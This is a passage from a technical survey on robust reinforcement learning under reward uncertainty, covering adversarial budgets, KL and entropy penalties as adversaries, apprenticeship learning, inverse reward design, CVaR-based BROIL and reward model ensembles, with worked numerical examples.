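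The guarantee holds only if the true reward is inside the ball. If A is really worth 0.5, the error equals the budget of 0.5 and the even split earns the guaranteed 0.65. If A is really worth 0, the error is 1.0, twice the budget, and the even split earns only 0.4.

### One shared budget or one for each state

Most reinforcement learning algorithms work state by state, computing each state's value from the reward for the next action and the value of the state that follows, and repeating this until the values converge. If an adversary has one budget for the whole reward function, the states can't be handled separately, because how much it can lower rewards in one state depends on how much of the budget it has used in the others. Researchers have usually avoided this problem by assuming *rectangularity*, meaning that the adversary has a separate budget for each state, or even for each state-action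 pair.

Each assumption leads to its own penalty:

| Budget | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One for each state-action pair | $\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\alpha(s,a)$ |
| One for each state | $\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\,\alpha(s)\,\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_q$ |
| One for the whole reward function | $\alpha\,\lVert\mu_\pi\rVert_q$ |

With a budget for each state-action pair, the agent subtracts from each reward the largest amount by which it could be too high. A budget for each state encourages the policy to vary its actions within every state. A budget shared across all pairs encourages the policy to spread its visits across state-action pairs.

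Separate budgets make the computation easier but can make the policy much more cautious. Suppose an agent faces the same three-action choice in ten different states and visits all ten equally often, whatever it does. If the adversary has an $L_1$ budget of 0.5 in each state, every state repeats the earlier example, so the best policy splits evenly between A and B and guarantees 0.65. If a single budget of 0.5 covers all ten states, the best policy always takes A and guarantees 0.95, because no state-action pair has an occupancy above 0.1 and the adversary can therefore take away only 0.05.

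Running the usual state-by-state calculation on a shared budget does not avoid this. Gadot and colleagues prove that the calculation gives the answer for the smallest set that contains the original set and has a separate budget for each state. In the ten-state example, the adversary in effect uses the full 0.5 in every state.

The caution is sometimes justified. If the adversary's shared budget were 5 instead of 0.5, the guarantee would be 0.65 again, so in this example only the total matters. Whether the total should grow with the number of states depends on where the errors come from. A fixed shared budget suits a few unrelated errors. But if annotators overlook the same kind of mistake in answers to every prompt, the total error grows with the number of prompts, and a shared budget that doesn't grow with it is too small.

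In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) give some evidence that excessive caution can lower worst-case performance. They generated ten decision problems, each with five actions and five candidate reward functions drawn at random. For one policy, they valued each action at the lowest of its five candidate rewards, which amounts to assuming a separate adversary for each action. This policy averaged 56% of the best achievable worst-case value, while choosing actions uniformly at random averaged 60%.

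To train against a shared budget, Gadot and colleagues estimate how often the current policy visits each pair and subtract the corresponding worst-case cut from the rewards. They then improve the policy on the reduced rewards and repeat. For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, they prove that an exact version of this procedure converges to the best worst-case value, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. The proof does not cover $p=1$, where the penalty is a maximum and has kinks.

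They first tested the method on small random problems with 5 to 15 states. At test time they drew 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution centred on the proxy, with correlated errors, and averaged the worst 5% of results. The shared budget gave better results than a separate budget for each state and was less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$.

They then trained agents on two standard simulated control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a four-legged robot walk. In each task the reward included a penalty that applied within a certain range, such as when the robot was close to the centre line, and the range changed at test time. The robust agents did better than ordinary ones once the range had moved well away from its training value. They also did better than agents trained on many different ranges, even though those agents had seen this kind of change in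 training. But the robust agents beat the ordinary ones even when the reward had not changed, so part of their lead may come from the penalty on the policy making training work better in general. The experimenters also designed the changes themselves, and these may not resemble the errors of a learned reward.

### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, start from the penalty and work out which rewards it protects against. Their main case is the KL penalty of RLHF:

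$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\frac1\beta\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The penalty weight is $1/\beta$, so a small $\beta$ means a strong penalty. This objective turns out to be the worst-case value of the policy against an adversary who must satisfy, in every state,

$$\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta\Delta(s,a)}\le1.$$

The average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$, weighted by how often the reference policy takes each action, may not exceed 1. This quantity equals 1 where the adversary leaves the reward unchanged. Lowering an action's reward raises it above 1, so the adversary must offset cuts to some actions' rewards by raising others.

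The proof for a single state takes one line. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and therefore

$$\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}}{\pi(a)}\le\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}.$$

Under the adversary's constraint the right-hand side is at most zero, so the policy can't lose more than $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$, which is exactly the penalty. It loses that much when the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 for every action, which gives the worst-case cut:

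$$\Delta(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The adversary lowers the reward of actions the policy takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of actions it takes less often. If the adversary is instead limited to a norm ball, the reduction depends on how often the policy takes an action, regardless of the reference policy.

In the three-action example, with its uniform reference policy and $\beta=5$, the best penalised policy takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{5\tilde R(a)}$.

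| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case cut | 0.154 | −0.046 | −0.646 |
| Reward after the cut | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.846 |

The policy's expected proxy reward is 0.936 and its penalty is 0.091, which leaves 0.846 after rounding. The adversary's rewards give all three actions this same value, so the policy also earns 0.846 under them. Brekelmans and colleagues call this equality between actions the indifference property, and it holds for the best penalised policy in general. In problems with several steps, each action's perturbed reward plus the value of what follows is the same for every action.

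Indifference explains why the policy mixes its actions. If one action were still better than the others after the cuts, the agent could gain by taking it more often. The adversary's rewards rule out such a gain, as did the cuts to 0.65, 0.65 and 0.2 under the $L_1$ budget. With other penalties, a policy may drop an action, and indifference then holds only among the actions that remain. In one of the paper's examples, which uses a different divergence, two actions are worth 1.1 and 0.8 before the perturbation and 1.05 and 0.95 after it, and the policy always takes the first.

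Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the cuts in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for turning towards the water. With a weak penalty, the cuts are small and the agent rarely leaves the best route. A strong penalty lets the agent withstand larger cuts but lowers its penalised value.

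The results for norm balls and KL penalties are both instances of a more general one. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that subtracting any convex penalty from the expected reward is equivalent to facing an adversary who can choose any reward function but is penalised for moving away from the proxy. The penalty on the policy determines the penalty on the adversary. For a norm penalty, the adversary can move the reward up to a distance $\alpha$ without being penalised, but no further. For a KL penalty, the adversary's penalty rises exponentially with the amount by which it lowers the reward. The paper also shows that the best policy under the penalty is always optimal, without the penalty, for the reward function that the adversary picks. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a chi-squared penalty by assuming a correlation between the proxy and the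 true reward.

The distinction between separate and shared budgets also applies to these penalties. A KL penalty on the policy constrains the adversary separately in each state, while a KL penalty on the occupancy measure imposes one constraint across all states and actions. If RLHF treats each prompt as a one-step problem, the two penalties are equal, because training doesn't change which prompts arrive. The guarantee then covers the larger set, which requires the average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ to be at most 1 over all prompts, but not for each prompt.

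### What the KL set leaves out

The adversary's constraint is demanding. Suppose the proxy overrates a single action by some amount $\delta$ and is right about all the others. The average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ is then

$$1+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\big(e^{\beta\delta}-1\big),$$

which is above 1 however small the error is, provided that the reference policy sometimes takes the action. The true reward is therefore outside the set, and the guarantee does not apply. For a true reward to be inside, the proxy must underrate some actions to make up for those it overrates. More precisely, the constraint implies that $\Delta$ averages zero or less under the reference policy, so that in each state the proxy may not flatter the reference policy. A fluent answer whose mistake the annotators overlook, and which the language model already gives before reinforcement learning, is likely to break this condition.

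In the three-action example with $\beta=5$, even if the adversary offsets a cut to A's reward by raising the rewards of B and C without limit, the cut can't exceed $\tfrac15\log3\approx0.22$. In general, the adversary can cut the reward of an action $a$ by at most $\tfrac1\beta\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a))$, which is higher for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. With $\beta=10$, for example, this limit is about 1.4 for a response with a probability of one in a million. Allowing larger cuts for rare responses is a point in favour of the KL penalty, because a reward model has the least data on them.

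A stronger penalty enlarges the set of reward functions but lowers the guaranteed value. Reducing $\beta$ from 5 to 1 raises the largest allowed cut to A's reward from 0.22 to 1.10 and lowers the guaranteed value from 0.846 to 0.720. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the set grows to include almost every reward function that gives the reference policy at least as much expected reward as the proxy does, and the best policy approaches the reference policy.

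Outside the set, a weaker bound still applies. The one-line proof above never needed the constraint until its last step, so for any true reward,

$$J(\pi,R)\ \ge\ J(\pi,\tilde R)-\frac1\beta\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta\Delta(s,a)}\Big].$$

The last term penalises the amount by which the errors break the constraint. If A is really worth 0.5 and $\beta=5$, the average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ is 4.73, the penalty is 0.31 and the bound is 0.53. The policy actually earns 0.58. Brekelmans and colleagues write the adversary's penalty with $x-1$ in place of $\log x$, where $x$ is the average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Their version also gives a valid bound, but it is much looser when the errors are large, and in this example it is only 0.10.

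Adding 0.31 to all three true rewards would bring them inside the set. Adding a constant to every reward never changes which policy is best, so the trained policy is the same whether or not the true reward meets the constraint. If it doesn't, the policy's guaranteed reward is lower.

A reward model's large overestimate of a rare action can pull the bound far below the penalised objective. In the earlier example where the reward model scored C at 1.7 instead of 0.2, the trained policy took C 94% of the time despite the KL penalty. The penalised objective is 1.25 in that case, but the bound is only 0.21, close to the policy's true reward of 0.24. A developer who knows only the proxy can calculate the penalised objective but not the term subtracted from it to get the bound, because that term depends on the unknown errors. If the errors have heavy enough tails under the reference policy, the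 term is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

### The dispute over entropy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for acting unpredictably instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, and researchers call the approach maximum entropy reinforcement learning. With $n$ actions,

$$H(\pi)=\log n-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}),$$

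so an entropy bonus of weight $1/\beta$ differs from a KL penalty towards the uniform policy only by the constant $\tfrac1\beta\log n$. Both lead to exactly the same policy. Even so, Eysenbach and Levine and Brekelmans and colleagues disagree about what that policy is robust to.

Eysenbach and Levine prove that the entropy objective is a worst-case value too, and draw two surprising conclusions. The policy is not robust with respect to the reward it trained on, and a larger entropy bonus shrinks the set of rewards to which it is robust. In their set, the adversary must satisfy

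$$\sum_ae^{\beta\Delta(a)}\le1,$$

with a plain sum where the KL version has an average. Leaving the proxy unchanged makes the sum equal to $n$, so the proxy is not in the set. Every term has to be at most 1, so no reward can be lower than its proxy value. In the three-action example with $\beta=5$, the worst the adversary can do is to raise all three rewards to 1.065. The entropy objective also equals 1.065, which is more than the best action earns under the proxy. It is a true guarantee, but only for reward functions that are at least as generous as the proxy everywhere. Under the proxy itself, the policy earns 0.936.

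Brekelmans and colleagues trace both conclusions to the constant $\tfrac1\beta\log n$, which is 0.22 here. Subtracting it lowers the guarantee from 1.065 to 0.846 and raises the limit on the sum from 1 to $n$. The set then includes the proxy and some reward functions that are worse than the proxy for some actions, and it grows with the bonus. The policy is the same, but the two papers give different guarantees for it. The second guarantee is more useful to a designer who worries that the proxy overestimates the true reward.

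Eysenbach and Levine also have evidence that seems to conflict with their second conclusion. In one experiment, they trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, and moved the puck partway through each test. Only the policy with the largest entropy bonus could handle large displacements. That experiment changed the environment and not the reward, so it doesn't settle the question. But in the same appendix as the surprising result, they also compare the sets by asking which other reward functions a set must cover if it covers a given one. In the plot of that comparison, larger bonuses give larger sets, and Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the plot matches their own.

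The entropy set can also help a designer who has a list of candidate rewards. Eysenbach and Levine look for a training reward low enough that its set contains every candidate, and then train on it with an entropy bonus. On the ten random problems described earlier, this reached 91% of the best worst-case value. It fell short of 100% because the set also contains many rewards that are not on the list.

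Their direct test of reward robustness is less informative. They scored policies on four simulated control tasks, using the worst reward in the entropy set. Policies trained with an entropy bonus did well, and those trained without one did not. But the worst reward is the proxy plus $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, whose average is the policy's entropy, so they scored the policies on nearly the same quantity that the successful ones had been trained to maximise.

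## Worst cases over rewards that fit demonstrations

A designer can build the uncertainty set from demonstrations of the task instead of centring it on a proxy. The adversary can then choose any reward function under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal, and the budget is how far the designer allows the demonstrator to fall below the best policy. An older approach lets the adversary ignore the demonstrator's choices and uses the demonstrations only as a score to beat.

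### Apprenticeship learning as a game

In apprenticeship learning, an agent learns to act in an environment with an unknown reward by watching an expert. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats this as a game between the agent and an adversary. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. In a driving task, the features might be speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The weights are unknown but non-negative and sum to one, so the designer must know which features are good and which are bad.

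Let $F(\pi)$ be the average value of each feature under a policy, with later steps discounted as usual. Expected reward is then $w\cdot F(\pi)$, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest worst-case margin over the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_w\; w\cdot\big(F(\pi)-F(\pi_E)\big).$$

The margin $v^*$ can't be negative, because an agent that copies the expert gets a margin of zero for every $w$. It is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

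The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's features with the expert's. It then multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the better the policy did on that feature, which shifts weight towards the features where the agent compares worst with the expert. After $T$ rounds, the agent picks one of the $T$ policies at random and follows it throughout. With enough rounds and demonstrations, this satisfies, with high probability,

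$$J(\pi,R)\ \ge\ J(\pi_E,R)+v^*-\varepsilon.$$

With ten features, an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 9,300 rounds and 10,800 demonstrations, ignoring smaller approximation errors. With a hundred features, the numbers rise only to about 18,700 and 14,900. If the features can't express the true reward exactly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the mismatch.

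An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's features, so its policy performed about as well or as badly as the expert's. On a simulated three-lane highway, it copied both of the experts below, while the game-theoretic algorithm did better.

| Expert | Expert's driving | Policy learned from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
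| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second | Medium speed, none of either |
| None | – | Medium speed, none of either |

Without an expert, the agent maximises its worst-case value and drives more safely than the agent that watched the fast expert. If the latter had slowed down, it would have scored lower than the expert under a reward that counts only speed, so the comparison makes it keep the expert's priorities.

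The improvement over the expert comes from knowing the signs of the features. If a designer is unsure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, $v^*$ becomes zero and the agent goes back to copying the expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of game and notes that the learner can outperform the expert using prior knowledge about the reward.

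### Rewards under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use the demonstrations to restrict the adversary. Their uncertainty set contains the weights under which the expert's regret is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\Big\{w:\ J(\pi_E,w)\ \ge\ \max_\pi J(\pi,w)-\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

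The agent then maximises its worst-case value over this set, without subtracting the expert's score.

Their own example has two routes and two possible reward functions, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The expert takes the top route.

| | Reward under $w_1$ | Reward under $w_2$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Under $w_2$ the expert falls 20 short of the best route. With a tolerance of 25, both reward functions therefore fit the demonstration, and so does any mixture of them. The maximin policy takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. The solution to the apprenticeship game would be the top route, because the bottom one earns 10 less than the expert under $w_1$.

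The agent's choice is insensitive to the budget. For any budget $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 20, the adversary can mix the two reward functions until the top route is worth exactly $90-\varepsilon$, so even a budget of 1 makes the agent reject the route it saw. If $w_1$ is the true reward, the agent does worse than the expert. Unlike the game, which guarantees a level of reward relative to the expert, the method guarantees an absolute level.

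An absolute guarantee also requires some prior knowledge of the rewards. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because the expert has no regret under it. If the set contains this function, no policy can guarantee more than zero. Scaling any reward function down far enough also brings the expert's regret within the tolerance. The two-route example avoids this problem because its set contains only mixtures of $w_1$ and $w_2$.

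An algorithm for this problem must be able to check whether a candidate $w$ belongs to the set. It computes the best policy for $w$ and compares the expert with it. If the expert falls short by more than $\varepsilon$, the best policy gives a linear inequality that excludes $w$ but no member of the set. The ellipsoid method uses these checks to repeatedly shrink a region that must contain the answer, and finds an exact solution in polynomial time. It is slow in practice, so Huang and colleagues also use follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round, the agent computes the best policy for the sum of all the adversary's past weights plus random noise, and the adversary does the same against the agent's past policies. Syed and Schapire's algorithm would not work here because it keeps a number for each of the adversary's basic options. They had one option per feature, but here the options are the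 corners of a set defined by demonstrations, and there can be exponentially many of them.

After $T$ rounds, a random choice among the policies comes within

$$\frac{k^2\big(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt T}$$

of the best worst-case value, with probability at least $1-2\xi$. For five features and 5,000 rounds, this is about 4.6 at 90% confidence. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 20, so the guarantee is loose.

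In the main experiment, an expert crossed a 10×10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to reach a goal in a 50×50 grid that also contained a fifth type. The tolerance was 0.5. Over 100 runs, the maximin policy never entered the fifth type and used the other four in much the same proportions as the expert. When the agent had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction, it kept further away from the fifth type but occasionally slipped onto it. The baseline was weak because it assigned the fifth type a random reward and treated that reward as correct.

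A second experiment used more than one expert. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar zone on either side of the centre. One expert had learned to avoid the left zone, and an agent trained on that expert alone avoided both zones. A second expert had earned extra reward in the right zone, and an agent trained on both experts would enter it. Each expert adds constraints, which shrink the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. The experts can come from different environments, as long as the features and the true weights are the same.

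### A written reward as evidence

Demonstrations are not the only evidence about what a designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that a person has written by hand. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a proxy that works well there. If $\tilde F$ holds the average feature totals of an agent trained on the proxy $\tilde w$ in that environment, the probability of the designer writing $\tilde w$ when the true weights are $w$ is

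$$P(\tilde w\mid w)=\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde F}}{Z(w)}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies, and $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. Combining this likelihood with a prior, a distribution over $w$ chosen in advance, gives a posterior distribution over the true weights.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde F$ is zero for every possible proxy. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the numerator and $Z(w)$. Its posterior equals its prior, so a proxy that gives lava no penalty is not evidence that lava is harmless.

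Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require training an agent on every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either with a sample of proxies or by treating the proxy as a set of $\beta$ demonstrations and running inverse reinforcement learning on them. They then draw weight vectors from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across those vectors.

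The adversary can choose one vector for the whole trajectory or a new one at each step. Choosing at each step is more conservative, like the separate budgets for each state discussed above, but it worked better in the tests. If the adversary must use one vector throughout, the sample must contain a single vector that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, and an approximate sample may not.

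Adding a constant to one of several reward functions can also change which option has the best worst case. Suppose one function gives A 1.0 and B 0.8, and another gives A 0.5 and B 0.8. The worst cases are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so the agent picks B. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the first function doesn't change how it ranks A and B, but the worst cases become 0 for A and $-0.2$ for B, so the agent picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each reward function relative to a common reference. Of the three references they tried, the average behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment worked best. The apprenticeship game avoids the problem because it subtracts the expert's reward.

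They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland and counted how often the agent entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. In the simplest version, the agent could recognise lava but had no reason to trust the proxy's weight on it. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but at test time one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The risk-averse agent reliably avoided lava in both versions.

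In harder versions, the agent saw only 50 noisy numbers per cell and had no feature for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the proxy directly to those numbers. It did much worse when the proxy used the output of a classifier that had been trained on dirt, grass and targets and sometimes mistook lava for a target.

An agent that uses this method avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that would turn out to be good. The method also fails if the prior contains no reward close to the true one. For example, if a cell's only features were its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would express the true reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) has the agent ask a person questions, so that it can become less cautious as it learns.

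### Balancing the average against the tail

Optimising strictly for the worst case ignores how likely each reward function is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that this leads to needless caution, as when a vacuum cleaner avoids a patch of red floor because it might be lava. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, usually inferred from demonstrations, and balances average performance against performance in bad cases.

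They measure the bad cases by *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For a confidence level $\alpha$, this is the average of a policy's expected reward over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the probability. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the threshold where that worst part begins. For any distribution,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\Big).$$

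In the three-action example, suppose that A is worth 1.0 with probability 85%, 0.5 with probability 10% and 0 with probability 5%, while B is worth 0.8 and C is worth 0.2, both with certainty. With $\alpha=0.9$, the worst tenth for A consists of the 5% chance that it is worth 0 and half of the 10% chance that it is worth 0.5.

| | Average | VaR at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
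| Always A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

If the 5% case were a disaster worth $-100$, A's VaR would still be 0.5, but its CVaR would fall to about $-50$. CVaR is also easier to optimise, because the policy with the best CVaR can be found by solving a linear program, whereas finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard.

BROIL maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[J(\pi,R)],$$

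where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. In the example, A scores $0.9\lambda+0.25(1-\lambda)$ and B scores 0.8, so the agent takes A only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.85.

CVaR is a worst case within a budget. It equals the lowest average an adversary can reach by multiplying each reward function's probability by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ while keeping the total at one. At $\alpha=0.9$ the limit is ten, so the adversary can raise the 5% case to 50% and put the rest on the case worth 0.5, which gives the 0.25 in the table. At $\alpha=0$ the adversary can't change the probabilities, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, CVaR approaches the strict worst case.

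Brown and colleagues first applied BROIL to a factory that must decide when to replace ageing machine parts. The cost of doing nothing was low on average but had a long tail that grew with the machine's age. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set $\alpha=0.99$, so CVaR averaged over the worst 20. With $\lambda=1$, the policy never replaced parts. With $\lambda=0$, it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ produced a large gain in CVaR for a small loss in average reward.

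The second test was a grid with red and white cells whose rewards were unknown. The only demonstration stayed on white cells and did not show what to do on the other side of the grid. When BROIL measured reward relative to the demonstrator and $\lambda$ was small, the agent avoided red entirely. When it measured absolute reward, the agent took a shortcut through one red cell even at $\lambda=0$, because the white cells on the longer route might also have negative rewards.

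Both versions of BROIL had better average and tail results than a later form of Syed and Schapire's game, but the test conditions favoured BROIL. Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the distribution that BROIL had optimised, rather than on a fixed true reward. They also ran the game without known feature signs, which forces it to copy the demonstrator.

Solving the linear program for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. The program requires a finite set of states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

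### Measuring what the data leave open

Demonstrations may be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a measure of this. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that fit all the data, $x$ the thing that the designer must choose, and $L(R,x)$ the loss from choosing $x$ if $R$ is the true reward. They call

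$$\mathcal{I}=\min_x\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}L(R,x)$$

the *uninformativeness* of the data for that purpose. It is the smallest loss that a designer can guarantee not to exceed. If $x$ is a policy and the loss is regret, it is the lowest achievable worst-case regret.

In the earlier example, where an optimal demonstrator always takes A, the uninformativeness is 0 if the agent can take A too. If the agent can't take A, and all rewards are between 0 and 1, it can do no better than toss a coin between B and C, and the uninformativeness is 0.5. The earlier theory of partial identifiability shows only whether the remaining ambiguity can change the answer. This measure also gives the size of the possible loss, so a designer can accept a small loss.

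The Rob-ReL algorithm is designed for one purpose, estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations from nearly optimal experts, comparisons between trajectories and comparisons between whole policies. It uses these data to estimate the constraints on the reward, then finds the largest difference $M$ and the smallest difference $m$ between the two policies' expected rewards across all reward functions that satisfy those constraints. Finding each value is a convex problem, which the algorithm solves by alternating between improving the reward function and raising the penalties on violated constraints. The best estimate is the midpoint $(M+m)/2$, and the uninformativeness is $(M-m)/2$. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem, provided at least one reward function satisfies every constraint with some margin.

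Lazzati and Metelli illustrate Rob-ReL on a simulated road, where a person called Alice values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. They gave the algorithm one demonstration constraint and five comparisons, and used it to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The gap could be anywhere from $-0.62$ to 1.02, so the estimate was 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true gap was 0.39. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward function from the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the six pieces of data did not determine which policy Alice prefers.

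*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), a second paper from the same year, is more critical of worst cases. Multiplying a reward function by a large number doesn't change which policies are optimal, so under the optimality model the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is unbounded and the worst-case regret can be infinite. A designer has to limit the size of the rewards, and it is unclear how this arbitrary limit biases the policy. Finding the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is also computationally hard in general. The paper proposes training on the average reward function in a bounded part of the set, which gives up the worst-case guarantee.

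### When the demonstrator model is wrong

A wrong model of the demonstrator can exclude the true reward from the set. The earlier demonstrator with a habit of choosing C takes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Under true rewards of 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, the demonstrator earns 0.72 on average, which is 0.28 less than the best policy, so a set with a tolerance of 0.2 excludes the true reward and one with a tolerance of 0.3 includes it. The designer can't calculate this shortfall from the demonstrations, because it depends on the true reward.

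A Boltzmann model does worse, even if $\beta$ is correct, because it ranks C above B. In a Bayesian method like BROIL, more data makes this problem worse. If $\beta=1$ and the choices follow these proportions, 100 demonstrations make the true reward function about 1,000 times less likely than the best-fitting one, and 200 make it about a million times less likely. CVaR protects little against this, because at $\alpha=0.99$ the adversary can raise a probability by a factor of at most 100.

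A tolerance accommodates more error but discards information. If A becomes unavailable, the set with a tolerance of 0.3 still includes a reward of 1 for B and 0 for C, as well as the reverse, so the policy with the lowest worst-case regret picks each with equal probability. Its expected true reward is 0.5. An agent that relies on the Boltzmann model takes C and gets 0.2, while one that knew the true reward would take B and get 0.8. Asking people to compare B and C directly could close the gap between 0.5 and 0.8.

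A tolerance also doesn't cover every kind of error. The designer must assume a discount factor to calculate the demonstrator's shortfall, and the theorems on demonstrator models described earlier show that a slightly wrong discount factor can produce a very wrong reward. Syed and Schapire's game is less exposed because its guarantee doesn't assume that the expert performs well. The game requires the right features with the right signs, and it guarantees only a policy that does about as well as the expert or better.

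## Worst cases over rewards that fit human preferences

RLHF usually trains a language model against one reward model, although many others would fit the same human comparisons about equally well. These reward models tend to agree on responses like those in the data and disagree on unusual ones. A robust method can use them as the uncertainty set and give each response its worst-case score, which lowers the scores of responses they disagree on. But if every reward model in the set scores a response too highly, its worst-case score is also too high.

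### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They then combined the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of each response in one of three ways: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple $c$ of the variance,

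$$\bar R-\frac{c}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k(R_i-\bar R)^2,\qquad \bar R=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R_i.$$

Suppose three reward models score responses A and B as follows, and $c=0.5$.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.9, −0.4 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

An agent trained on either of the first two models alone would choose A, while all three rules choose B. The mean rule favours B only because the third model's score for A is so low. If that score were 0.4, A's mean would be 0.77 and the mean rule would favour A, but the minimum would still favour B, and so would the variance rule for any $c$ above about 0.25.

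Taking the minimum reward across the models works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. The minimum has no parameter to tune, but it lets the adversary choose a different reward model for each response, which is more cautious than requiring one model for the whole policy.

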